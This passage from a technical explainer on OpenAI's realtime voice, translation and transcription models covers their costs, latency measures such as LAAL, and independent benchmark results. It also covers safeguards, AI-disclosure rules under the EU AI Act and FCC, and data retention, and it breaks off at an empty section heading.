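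Without caching, the cost also depends heavily on how often the speakers take turns. If the same ten minutes contained 40 exchanges instead of 20, the cost would rise from $3.22 to $6.10. With caching, it would rise only from $0.69 to $0.74.

Caching is automatic, but OpenAI does not guarantee it, and developers can break it by accident. It works only up to the first difference between the new input and the old. Instructions and tool definitions come at the start of the conversation, so changing them makes everything after them count as new. If a developer did this just before the twentieth reply, the 8,550 tokens of earlier conversation would cost 27 cents for that reply. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-Realtime-1.5 includes replacing the instructions and tools at each stage of a call, which can keep the agent focused but breaks caching at each change.

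With caching, 2,000 tokens of text instructions would add about 2 cents to the cost of the call. Reasoning could add much more. OpenAI charges $24 per million tokens of text output, and if it bills reasoning at that rate, 500 tokens of reasoning before each of the 20 replies would add 24 cents, raising the cost of the call by about a third. Tool calls also add to the cost because they lead to further responses, each of which takes the conversation so far as input. A two-second preamble costs about a quarter of a cent, and silence from the caller usually costs nothing because voice activity detection filters it out.

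### What early customers reported

OpenAI's launch customers reported large improvements, but they measured these in their own tests and published few details. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) lists seven companies as launch customers for GPT-Realtime-2, including Zillow, Glean, Genspark and Priceline.

Zillow gave the most specific result. On its hardest adversarial benchmark, a set of calls designed to make the agent fail, the success rate rose from 69% to 95%. The Next Web takes the lower figure to be the previous model's score. Zillow attributes the 26-point gain to the new model "after prompt optimization" but doesn't say whether it had tuned the old model's prompt as carefully, so some of the gain may come from a better prompt. Zillow also found the new model "materially more robust" at complying with fair housing rules, US laws against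 discrimination in housing, but gave no number.

Glean, which makes an AI assistant for searching a company's internal information, reported a 42.9% relative increase in helpfulness over the previous version in its own evaluations. Latent Space quotes the figure without a starting value or a definition of helpfulness, so the increase could have been from 35% to 50%, for example, or from 7% to 10%.

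Genspark switched its Call for Me Agent, which makes phone calls for users, to GPT-Realtime-2 and reported a 26% increase in its "effective conversation rate" and fewer dropped calls. Both measures are closer to what matters to a business than a helpfulness score is. It's unclear from Latent Space's account of the announcement what counts as an effective conversation, or whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

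Priceline reported no result. OpenAI says only that Priceline is "working toward" a future in which travellers manage whole trips by voice. Priceline also uses Anthropic's Claude to power Penny, its AI travel assistant, according to Customer Experience Dive.

The companies OpenAI chose to quote at the launch were unlikely to report failures. One developer, whose product turns spoken commands into structured tool calls for planning software, reported much worse results in the forum post *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*. On the developer's own test set, gpt-realtime succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, GPT-Realtime-1.5 about 75%, and GPT-Realtime-2 between 0 and 20%. Some GPT-Realtime-2 responses took 14 seconds.

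The developer had been building the product around gpt-realtime since November 2025, so the test favoured the older model. Zillow's prompt optimisation may similarly have favoured GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI warns that prompts written for earlier models may need restructuring for GPT-Realtime-2, and recommends comparing representative conversations before and after the switch.

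## GPT-Realtime-Translate: interpreting speech as it is spoken

GPT-Realtime-Translate has to translate each sentence while the speaker is still saying it. GPT-Realtime-2 waits for a caller to finish before replying, but a conference speaker may talk for an hour, which is too long for a translator to wait. The difficulty of translating mid-sentence depends on the two languages, particularly on where each puts its verbs.

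### Waiting for the verb

Suppose a German customer tells the clothes shop:

> Ich habe die blaue Jacke am Montag im Laden zurückgegeben.

Word for word, this is "I have the blue jacket on Monday in the shop returned". The German word for "returned" comes tenth and last, whereas "returned" is the second word in natural English: "I returned the blue jacket at the shop on Monday." Until the customer says that last word, the sentence could just as well end with *gekauft* (bought) or *vergessen* (left behind).

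An interpreter could wait for the verb, but the listener would then hear almost nothing until the sentence ended, and the interpreter would have to translate it while listening to the next one. Guessing the verb is faster but risks a mistake. "I bought the blue jacket" is a reasonable guess about a clothes shop, but here the speaker returned it. The interpreter could also rearrange the English: "The blue jacket, on Monday, in the shop: I returned it." This is accurate and prompt but clumsy. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such rewording, along with splitting and condensing sentences, among the ways translation systems keep up with a speaker.

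A wrong guess does more harm in speech than in captions, because software can correct a caption but can't take back a spoken word. *Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between delay and errors that the system can't reverse.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its developer guide how GPT-Realtime-Translate chooses between waiting and speaking. Deng and colleagues explain this for their model, Babelfish, which translates between English and Chinese. After every 320 milliseconds of audio, Babelfish either adds to its translation or waits for more. To teach it when to wait, the researchers took recordings with finished translations and gave an existing model longer and longer stretches of each recording. At each step they measured the probability the model gave each word of the translation. They counted a word as ready once its probability was close to what it was with the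 whole recording.

In the German example, "I" would be ready almost at once, but "returned" would be ready only after *zurückgegeben*. "The blue jacket" would also be ready early, but it would have to wait for "returned" because the words must come out in order.

### Measuring the lag

A common measure in this research is length-adaptive average lagging, or LAAL, which Papi and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares a system with an imaginary interpreter who starts at the same moment as the speaker and spreads the translation evenly over the speech. For each translated word, the calculation takes the time at which the system produced it and subtracts the time at which the imaginary interpreter would have done so. LAAL is the average of these differences:

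LAAL = (1/n) × Σ [tᵢ − (i − 1) × T / L], for i = 1 to n

Here tᵢ is when the system outputs word i, T is the duration of the speech, and L is the number of words in the system's translation or a reference translation, whichever is longer. Using the longer one prevents a system from improving its score by padding its translation. The average stops at word n, the first word the system outputs after the speaker has finished.

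Say the German sentence takes five seconds. The English version has ten words, so the imaginary interpreter produces one every half second. A system that waits for the verb before saying anything has a LAAL of 5 seconds, ignoring computing time. Another system says "I" after one second and then waits:

((1 − 0) + (5 − 0.5)) / 2 = 2.75 seconds

The second system's lag is just over half the first's, but both systems' listeners learn at the same moment that the customer returned the jacket.

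Google uses two other measures for its live translators, which Google DeepMind defines in its *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026). Initial latency is the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech. Word-level latency is the average time from the end of a word to the start of its translation.

The delay before a translation starts and its word-level latency can move in opposite directions. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports Google's results for Gemini 4 Live Translate, which Google began releasing on 2 December 2026. On 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, the new model started speaking after 1.83 seconds, compared with 3.20 for its predecessor, but word-level latency rose from 4.00 to 4.81 seconds. The quality score also rose, from 0.54 to 0.64 out of 1, so the extra lag may have allowed better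 translations.

### How a translation session works

A translation session has its own endpoint, a separate address on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Realtime translation* describes the process:

1. The app connects and gives the target language. OpenAI's example doesn't specify a source language, so the model presumably identifies that itself.
2. The app sends audio continuously, including the silence between phrases.
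3. While the speaker is talking, the server returns translated speech and two sets of transcript deltas, one in the original language and one in the target language. An app can use either as subtitles.
4. When the speaker has finished, the app asks to close the session. The server translates whatever audio it still has, sends the remaining speech and text, and confirms that it is done.

The last step is necessary because the translation is always a few seconds behind the speaker. If the app disconnected as soon as the speaker stopped, the audience could miss the end of the final sentence. OpenAI's sample code waits up to 15 seconds for it.

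The session differs from a voice-agent session in most respects:

| | Voice-agent session | Translation session |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Assistant | Interpreter |
| Output begins | After the user's turn | While the speaker is talking |
| App can request a response | Yes | No, the audio alone drives the output |
| Tool calls | Yes | No |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Billing | By token | By minute |

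If a customer asks in English where a parcel is, GPT-Realtime-Translate translates the question into spoken Spanish without looking up the parcel or answering. Google makes the same distinction between assistant and interpreter in *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the guide to its own service.

Without turns, the developer has no silence threshold to set, and a speaker who pauses to think doesn't trigger a premature reply. The smaller context window listed in OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-translate* is probably not much of a handicap, because an interpreter mostly needs the last few sentences. However, a name from the start of a long lecture might no longer be available at the end.

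Developers can neither choose the output voice nor clone the speaker's, according to Gradium, which sells a competing translator. OpenAI recommends checking that the voice stays consistent. Google DeepMind warns that the voice of its rival model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, may change gender or shift after a long pause.

### More than 70 languages in, 13 out

GPT-Realtime-Translate accepts speech in more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. Soniox, another competitor, lists the 13 as English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Indonesian and Vietnamese.

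A lecturer therefore has a much wider choice of languages than the audience. In a conversation, both people's languages need to be among the 13. A Tamil speaker can phone a shop assistant and be heard in English, but the reply can't be translated into Tamil, so the caller would have to hear it in Hindi or another language on the list. Google advertises translation between more than 70 languages for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, and Soniox offers more than 60 in either direction.

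Each session produces one output language. If an English lecture has Spanish and French listeners, the app opens two sessions and sends the same audio to both. A conversation needs a session for each direction. For example, when a customer calls a shop, one session translates the caller for the shop assistant and the other translates the assistant for the caller.

OpenAI also advises developers to keep each speaker's audio on a separate track. Mixing everyone into a single stream makes it harder to tell who said what, label the captions, and handle two people talking at once.

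### What an hour of translation costs

OpenAI charges $0.034 a minute, so one session costs $2.04 an hour. Soniox puts Gemini 3.5 Live Translate at about $2.21 an hour.

The number of sessions makes much more difference to the bill than the choice between these two. OpenAI gives a rough formula for group calls:

sessions ≈ active speakers × target languages

| Use | Sessions | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
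| Lecture into one language | 1 | $2.04 |
| Two-way call | 2 | $4.08 |
| Lecture into five languages | 5 | $10.20 |
| Meeting with four speakers and three target languages | About 12 | About $24.48 |

Twelve sessions is an upper estimate, because people who share a language don't need translation between them. If two of the four people speak English, one Spanish and one French, each person's speech needs translating into only two other languages, so eight sessions are enough, which together cost $16.32 an hour.

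In a two-way call, each person may talk for only half the time, but the app also sends their silence. OpenAI bills by the duration of the audio, so silence presumably costs as much as speech, unlike a caller's silence with GPT-Realtime-2. The two sessions together cost 6.8 cents a minute, about the same as the ten-minute voice-agent call in the earlier example with caching.

Translating a lecture costs the same for ten listeners as for ten thousand if the developer's server opens one session per language and sends the translation to everyone. OpenAI also describes a simpler setup for small rooms, where each listener's browser opens its own sessions. This is wasteful when many people want the same language, since 50 people listening in French would mean paying for the same translation 50 times.

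OpenAI limits accounts on the lowest paid tier to 50 minutes of audio per minute, enough for 50 simultaneous sessions, or four meetings of 12 sessions each. The highest tier allows 850 minutes.

### What BolnaAI, Deutsche Telekom and Vimeo reported

OpenAI's launch announcement gives three examples of customers using the model, and only BolnaAI's includes a number. BolnaAI, which builds voice agents for India, tested the model in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu and reported word error rates 12.5% lower than any other model it tried. It also reported fewer fallbacks, more completed tasks and a delay short enough for natural conversation, but it gave no figures for these and did not define a fallback.

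The 12.5% is probably a relative reduction, but it is hard to interpret without a starting value, which Glean's figure for GPT-Realtime-2 also lacks. BolnaAI also doesn't name the other models or give the size of the test.

A word error rate also doesn't show how good a translation is, because it measures the accuracy of transcripts. For that reason, and because the model can't produce Tamil or Telugu, BolnaAI most likely scored the model's transcript of the original speech, so the result would concern recognition. Recognition matters because a translator that mistakes *gekauft* for *verkauft* (sold) can't translate the sentence correctly. But a model can transcribe the German perfectly and still use the wrong verb in English.

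BolnaAI might instead have compared translations into Hindi or English with a reference translation. That would be worse, because the measure penalises harmless rewording. Take "I returned the blue jacket at the shop on Monday" as the reference:

- "I took the blue jacket back to the shop on Monday" has the right meaning but contains two substitutions and an insertion, for a word error rate of 30%.
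- "I bought the blue jacket at the shop on Monday" has the wrong meaning but contains a single substitution, for a word error rate of 10%.

So the wrong translation gets the better score. BolnaAI's claim about completed tasks would be stronger evidence of useful translation, if it included numbers.

Deutsche Telekom was testing the model for customer support calls in which customers speak the language they prefer. OpenAI says that lower delay and better fluency can make such calls more natural, but gives no results from the trial. Vimeo demonstrated the model translating a product education video as it played, though one demonstration doesn't show how often the translation is wrong.

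### Tests by rival companies

Three companies outside OpenAI published comparisons. Each has its own translator to promote, so none is a neutral tester, but their results still provide some evidence of how OpenAI's model compares with Google's.

The most detailed evaluation is by Deng and colleagues, some of whom are from Timekettle, a maker of translation earbuds. Between 30 October and 1 November 2026, they tested four commercial services on 11 sets of English and Chinese recordings, ranging from single sentences read aloud to complete scientific talks. They scored the text the services returned, not the speech. Their main quality measure was COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation by comparing it with the original and a reference translation.

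On long, continuous recordings, the services scored as follows. Each cell gives the COMET score, where higher is better, and then the lag.

| Service | Scientific talks, English to Chinese | Spontaneous speech, English to Chinese | Spontaneous speech, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 84.1, 4.50 s | 77.5, 4.86 s | 74.5, 4.15 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (Google) | 83.1, 1.98 s | 76.3, 2.24 s | 72.2, 2.06 s |
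| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate (Alibaba) | 86.6, 4.07 s | 82.2, 3.69 s | 77.5, 3.56 s |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 (ByteDance) | 86.2, 2.51 s | 81.7, 2.78 s | 78.0, 2.82 s |

OpenAI's model scored one to two points higher than Google's here but was more than two seconds further behind the speaker. Waiting longer before speaking may have helped its score, but ByteDance's service was both faster and more accurate than OpenAI's, so a good translation doesn't necessarily require such a long lag.

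GPT-Realtime-Translate had the longest lag of the four services on all 11 sets. Its small lead in quality over Gemini reversed on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud, where Gemini scored about one point higher in both directions.

The researchers sent the audio from mainland China and reached OpenAI's and Google's models through proxies, which adds delay and makes the comparison with the two Chinese services less fair. The delay probably doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI and Google, unless one proxy was much slower. GPT-Realtime-Translate returned valid results for only part of CoVoST 2, another set of read speech, so its scores there are estimates.

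OpenAI's model does worse on BLEU, an older metric that counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with the reference. It had the lowest BLEU score of the study's six systems on 10 of the 11 sets. On the scientific talks it scored 38.4 to Gemini's 48.3, even though its COMET score was slightly higher than Gemini's. Its Chinese text contained English punctuation, which may have lowered its BLEU scores somewhat. Deng and colleagues accept that people would have to judge the translations to settle such disagreements between metrics.

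Gradium tested everyday conversation in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The average lag was 3.6 seconds for OpenAI's model, 2.9 for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate and 3.0 for Gradium's own translator. Gradium's translator beat Gemini on MetricX, a neural measure similar in purpose to COMET, but only matched OpenAI's model. This suggests that OpenAI's translations were somewhat better than Google's, and again slower, in languages that Deng and colleagues did not test. Gradium doesn't explain how it measured lag, and its recordings are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

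VoiceFrom, the third company, scored higher than OpenAI on accuracy in six of eight language pairs. In *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate against four other live translation systems*, Saleh, who is building VoiceFrom's translator, used a language model to mark individual translation errors and rate their severity. The median delay between a phrase and its translation was 5.4 seconds for OpenAI and 7.3 for VoiceFrom. Saleh describes OpenAI's model as fast but more prone to errors, which is nearly the reverse of the other two results, though the comparison here was with a slower system. The summary also contradicts itself, listing OpenAI as fastest in one line and Google Meet in another. VoiceFrom published its testing software, so others can at least check the method.

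These lags of roughly three to five and a half seconds can't be compared directly, because the companies used different languages, networks and definitions of lag. Deng and colleagues and Gradium both tested Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, not the version Google began releasing in December.

All three companies relied on automatic scoring, which may be poorly suited to live interpreting. Yan and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei's translation centre, argue that measures designed for written text, including BLEU and COMET, can fail to distinguish a sensible condensation from a mistake. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) evaluates spoken output by first running a speech recogniser on the translated audio to obtain text and timings, so the recogniser's errors could count against the translator.

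OpenAI tells developers not to depend on automatic scores and recommends that bilingual reviewers check translations of real audio, particularly names, numbers, dates, currencies, specialist terms and passages where the speaker switches language. Developers who need exact names should collect a set of test recordings before launch and review the failures by hand.

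## GPT-Realtime-Whisper: text while the speaker is still talking

GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes speech in its original language. Like GPT-Realtime-Translate, it can wait for more speech or produce output immediately and risk an error, but an app can correct text that is already on screen.

Some of OpenAI's older transcription models also worked in a Realtime API session, but they were of little use for captions. In the forum thread *Realtime streaming transcription*, a developer using gpt-4o-mini-transcribe reported receiving no text until the user stopped talking. OpenAI designed GPT-Realtime-Whisper to produce text while the speaker is still talking.

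### From audio chunks to a final transcript

Suppose the clothes shop takes spoken messages and shows staff the text as it arrives. A customer says, "I'd like to return a jacket. The order code is AC-42." OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* describes what happens:

1. The app opens a transcription session and selects the model. It can also name the language, which helps accuracy and speed.
2. The app sends the customer's speech in small chunks, each a fraction of a second long.
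3. While the customer is talking, the server returns transcript deltas, perhaps "I'd like", then "to return", then "a jacket". The app adds each one to the screen.
4. When the customer pauses, the app commits the audio, meaning that it sends a message to mark the end of that stretch of speech.
5. The server returns a final transcript of the stretch, which replaces the provisional text.

The final transcript may differ from the deltas, so words that staff have already read can change. Final transcripts of two stretches of speech can also arrive in the wrong order, but each has an identifier that lets the app put it in the right place.

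The app has to commit the audio itself, because GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't work with the voice activity detection on OpenAI's servers. A developer can run detection software in the app, give the user a button, or commit at intervals. A badly timed commit could split "AC-42" between two transcripts. Waiting too long may also run into the model's output limit. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-Realtime-Whisper*, lists a maximum output of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and a context window of 16,000 tokens. If the output maximum applies to each committed stretch of audio, a lecturer could reach it in about ten minutes.

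*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the final text takes to arrive after the audio ends. The median wait was 0.74 seconds, and 90% of transcripts arrived within 0.83 seconds. The fastest of the 11 systems tested took 0.31 seconds. If the shop's app waits for half a second of silence before it commits, staff would see the final text about 1.2 seconds after the customer stops talking.

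### The delay setting

Developers can choose how long the model waits before it produces text. OpenAI suggests these starting points:

| Level | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| minimal | Speed matters most |
| low | Live captions |
| medium | A balance of speed and accuracy |
| high | Accuracy matters more than showing text at once |
| xhigh | The app can tolerate the longest delay |

Waiting helps because later words often show what an earlier one was. After "I'd like", the customer says something that could be "to" or "two". It was "to" if the next word is "return", and "two" if the customer goes on to order "blue jackets". A model that writes the word immediately has to guess, but with another half second it can use what comes next to decide. If it guesses wrong and writes "I'd like two return a jacket", one word out of six is wrong, which is a word error rate of 17%.

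OpenAI doesn't give the delay in milliseconds for any level, because the delay can vary with the model's configuration. It tells developers to measure the delay themselves, using recordings from real microphones and phone lines, with the accents and background noise they expect.

Apparently no one has published a comparison of the five levels for this model. Mansoor and colleagues compared two of them on GPT-Live-Transcribe, which OpenAI released in July 2026 as its successor. On English read in a quiet room, the word error rate was 9.3% at minimal and 7.4% at low, but the final transcript took about 0.75 seconds at both. A developer in the forum thread *Realtime API Transcription Feedback* likewise found that the level changed when the first text appeared but had little effect on when the final transcript arrived. If GPT-Realtime-Whisper behaves the same way, a short delay won't speed up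 an app that uses only the final transcript, and it might make the transcript less accurate.

### Drug names, order codes and speaker labels

Some transcription models accept a prompt that describes the recording or lists words to expect. A clinic might list "metoprolol" and "atorvastatin", two common heart medicines, to make the correct spelling more likely. GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't support prompts, and according to OpenAI's API reference, *Realtime*, it doesn't accept a separate list of keywords either. Its knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, so it may well misspell the name of a newer drug, and the developer can't supply the correct spelling.

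The app can still check the text afterwards, for example against a list of the drugs the clinic prescribes. OpenAI's guide also shows how to request log probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each token. An app could use them to highlight low-probability words for a person to check.

In English dictation, Mansoor and colleagues found that GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribed 90.7% of names correctly and 95.6% of other words. The test included only 183 words from names, so the difference may be due to chance. The names were mostly everyday names of people, products and apps, and drug names could be harder.

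In the same test, the model also spelled out 31% of the numbers that the script had in digits, which is a problem for order codes. "AC forty-two" is an accurate transcript, but a search for "AC-42" won't find it unless the app converts the number first.

For speaker labels, which show who said what, OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) directs developers to gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, a model for recorded files that doesn't work in the Realtime API. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 26 February 2027, and neither of the replacements it suggests provides speaker labels. If each person has a separate microphone or phone line, a live app can open a session for each and label the text itself. This doesn't work when people share one microphone, such as on a meeting table.

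OpenAI called GPT-Realtime-Whisper an alternative for live transcription and "not a blanket replacement" for its other models. In the June 2026 edition of its guide, it recommended gpt-4o-transcribe when accuracy mattered more than live text. By late November, OpenAI was advising developers in *Realtime transcription* to start with GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio.

### Accuracy in independent tests

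Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, published results for GPT-Realtime-Whisper and its rivals on 1 June. The test used about eight hours of English speech, streamed in real time. Speech typical of requests to a voice agent counted for half of the score, and speech from the European Parliament and company earnings calls counted for a quarter each.

GPT-Realtime-Whisper's final transcripts had a word error rate of 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime and 3.7% for Cartesia's Ink-2.

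Artificial Analysis also scored the first text to arrive after the speaker stopped. For OpenAI's model, this text had a word error rate of 7.5%, 2.4 percentage points worse than the final transcript. The average difference across all models was 0.7 points. However, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* advises against comparing the two scores directly. The first text often leaves out the speaker's last words, so some of the extra errors may be words that had not yet arrived. Either way, a voice agent that acts on the first text is more likely to get the request wrong than one that waits for the final transcript.

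Mansoor and colleagues tested a wider range of voices and recording conditions in October and early November 2026. They work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own speech recogniser, but they released their code, their own English recordings and the transcripts. They did not set a delay level for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. They scored only final transcripts, so their results do not show how accurate captions are when they first appear.

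| English recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| One reader, quiet room | 5.0% |
| One reader, fan running | 3.7% |
| One reader, whispering | 8.4% |
| 107 speakers in a studio, normal voice | 1.2% |
| 107 speakers in a studio, whispering | 2.1% |
| 100 audiobook readers, original recordings | 3.0% |
| The same audiobooks, distant microphone | 8.8% |
| Distant microphone, television on | 41.2% |
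| Distant microphone, several people talking | 93.6% |

The reader dictated different messages in each condition, so the first three rows don't show that a fan helps. The error rates in these rows come from comparing the transcript with what the reader actually said, and "seven" in place of "7" counts as an error. When the transcript is compared with the script instead, the error rate in the quiet room rises to 8.2%, largely because the reader repeated or corrected some words and the model wrote those down too. Someone dictating an email would have to delete them.

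With several people talking in the background, the model left out 91.6% of the words, so captions from a distant microphone in a crowded hall could be almost blank. All the systems did badly in this condition, but Zoom's Scribe had a much lower error rate of 38.7%, and only 10.3% with the television on. When the 107 studio speakers whispered, however, Scribe left out 23% of the words and OpenAI's model left out 0.4%.

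The researchers also tested 11 other sets of 20 short clips each, covering a range of languages and dialects. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's word error rate was 3.2% in German, 7.2% in French, 11.8% in Hindi and 12.3% in Urdu, and ranged from 3.9% to 7.9% across the three varieties of Spanish. In Mandarin, where they counted errors by character instead of by word, the rate was 6.8%.

Error rates varied far more within Arabic, at 7.1% for Modern Standard Arabic, 28.9% for Saudi dialects and 55.9% for Emirati. The other systems also did poorly on both groups of dialects. Some of the errors may only be spelling differences, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct word can fail to match the reference transcript.

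The researchers tested language switches by joining clips in two languages. GPT-Realtime-Whisper left out one of the languages in 11% of its transcripts. The open version of Whisper, which they ran on their own servers, left one out for 45% of recordings that included English and 87% of those that didn't. For ten clips without speech, GPT-Realtime-Whisper produced no text, while OpenAI's older hosted version of Whisper produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

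OpenAI published two error rates of its own for GPT-Realtime-Whisper in July 2026, when it announced the model's successor in *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*. The model's error rate was 20.33% across 22 languages in Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, and 11.65% on real-world recordings in nine languages. The announcement gives only these averages, so developers can't tell which languages raise them.

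### What an hour of transcription costs

GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs $0.017 a minute, or $1.02 an hour, half the price of GPT-Realtime-Translate. The table compares this with the rival prices Artificial Analysis listed in June 2026 and with GPT-Transcribe, OpenAI's current model for recorded files. GPT-Transcribe costs $0.0045 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*. The error rate for GPT-Transcribe is from Artificial Analysis's test for recorded files, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs*.

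| Model | Audio | Cost per hour | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Live | $1.02 | 5.1% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | Live | $0.39 | 3.6% |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | Live | $0.24 | 3.7% |
| Soniox | Live | $0.12 | 11.9% |
| GPT-Transcribe | Recorded | $0.27 | 3.3% |

GPT-Realtime-Whisper was at the top of the price range that Artificial Analysis found for live services. ElevenLabs and Cartesia were both cheaper and more accurate in Artificial Analysis's English test, so price and accuracy alone give little reason to choose OpenAI's model for English. A developer might still prefer the model for its handling of mixed languages, or to avoid adding another supplier to an app that already uses the Realtime API.

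For a shop with ten phone lines busy eight hours a day, live transcription would cost $81.60 a day with OpenAI and $31.20 with ElevenLabs. If nobody needs the text during the call, GPT-Transcribe could process the recordings for $21.60.

OpenAI lets accounts on the lowest paid tier send 100 minutes of audio per minute, enough for 100 live streams at once. The highest tier allows 1,300 minutes of audio per minute.

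### Captions, meeting notes and translated calls

OpenAI suggests low delay for live captions, which is a reasonable start. If too many words appear wrong and then change, medium delay may be easier to read. At a conference, microphone position may matter more than the delay level, because the model did badly with distant microphones and background voices.

Meeting notes seldom need to appear while people are talking, so transcribing a recording with GPT-Transcribe would usually be cheaper and more accurate. If participants want to follow the text live, high delay makes more sense than low, because they can wait a little longer for a better transcript. In a four-person video call, a separate session for each person would identify the speakers, but it would cost $4.08 an hour if the app sent everyone's audio throughout, compared with $1.02 for one session with the combined audio.

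The xhigh level suits a record of a translated call because nobody needs to read the text until later. Microsoft recommends running GPT-Realtime-Whisper alongside GPT-Realtime-Translate to keep a transcript in the original language. For a two-way call, two transcription sessions would add as much as $2.04 an hour to the $4.08 for translation. A translation session already returns a transcript of the original speech, so developers should check whether that transcript is good enough before paying for another.

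A second transcript can help a reviewer find mistakes. If it contains *gekauft* (bought) but the English translation has "sold", the translation is probably wrong. But GPT-Realtime-Whisper can also mishear a word that the translator got right. OpenAI similarly warns developers of voice agents to treat the transcript of a caller's speech as a rough guide to what the voice model understood, because a separate model produces it. The shop would need the recording to settle a dispute over what a customer said.

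## Safeguards, disclosure and privacy

OpenAI runs classifiers on live Realtime API sessions to detect content that its rules forbid, and it can halt a conversation when they find some. It gives no figures for how often this happens or how often the classifiers are wrong. False alarms could be a particular problem in translated calls. If a customer reports a threat through GPT-Realtime-Translate, the model has to repeat the threat, and a classifier could mistake the report for forbidden content.

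Developers can add their own checks, called guardrails, with the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. The clothes shop might use one to stop its agent from reading out a customer's full address. Guardrails have less time to work in speech than in text, because the caller may hear the start of a sentence before the model has finished producing it.

A developer can also attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to a session. OpenAI suggests a hashed user ID, which is scrambled so that it doesn't reveal who the customer is. If a customer misuses the shop's agent, OpenAI can then act against that person instead of the whole shop. Identifiers are optional, and developers have to send them again for every session. They also work only if the developer can tell who is using the app, which is often not the case on a phone line.

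OpenAI bans developers from using or passing on the models' output for spam or deception. Its *Usage policies*, as revised in October 2025, also ban fraud, scams, impersonation, and automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, insurance and medicine. A property company's AI agent could therefore book a viewing, but a person would have to review a decision to reject a tenant.

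### Telling callers they are talking to AI

Developers must make it clear to users that they are talking to AI, unless the context makes this obvious. It often won't be obvious on a phone call with a natural-sounding voice, so the simplest way to comply is for the agent to say so in the greeting.

In the European Union, companies now also have a legal duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that this duty comes from the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the rules apply whatever an AI system's risk classification, so they cover an agent that tracks parcels as well as one that takes medical calls.

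A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but left most of Article 50 unchanged. One exception was the duty to label AI-generated content, which providers of existing generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to meet, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. This extension, which has now ended, presumably covered OpenAI's three models because they were released in May.

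Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that Article 50 also covers emotion recognition. A shop that used a voice model to flag angry callers might have to tell callers it was doing this.

US federal rules focus on consent. In February 2024 the FCC, which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), a business that places such calls needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. It must also identify itself and follow opt-out rules, and it risks a class action over any call made without consent. Telemarketing calls require written consent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes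 AI generated voices* (2024).

These rules concern calls that a business makes, so they could apply if the clothes shop's agent phoned a customer about a late parcel, but not if the customer phoned the shop.

In September 2024 the FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls, including a requirement to disclose the use of AI during the call. That requirement was still "unsettled" in 2026, according to CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide from a voice-agent company. If the FCC has not adopted it since, OpenAI's disclosure policy is stricter for developers than the FCC's rules.

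### What OpenAI stores, and where

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include conversation content. It keeps no other copy of a Realtime API conversation, so a business that wants recordings in case of a dispute has to make them itself. OpenAI promises in *Your data* not to train models on API data unless the developer opts in.

Developers who handle sensitive calls can apply for zero data retention, which keeps customers' content out of the logs. OpenAI has to approve each application, and the developer is then responsible for making sure users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can still withdraw a model from the arrangement for a specific customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

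OpenAI said at launch that the Realtime API "fully supports EU Data Residency", meaning that a developer can keep customers' content in Europe. All three models qualify, but with conditions:

- The developer needs approval for zero data retention or a similar control.
- OpenAI adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. This raises an hour of translation from $2.04 to about $2.24.
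- Tracing, which records an agent's steps so that developers can find faults, does not yet comply with EU data residency.
- Account details and usage statistics may still leave Europe.

With the European option, OpenAI stores content and runs the models in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The British option covers only storage, so OpenAI could process a London clinic's calls abroad.

### Imitated voices and guesses about the speaker

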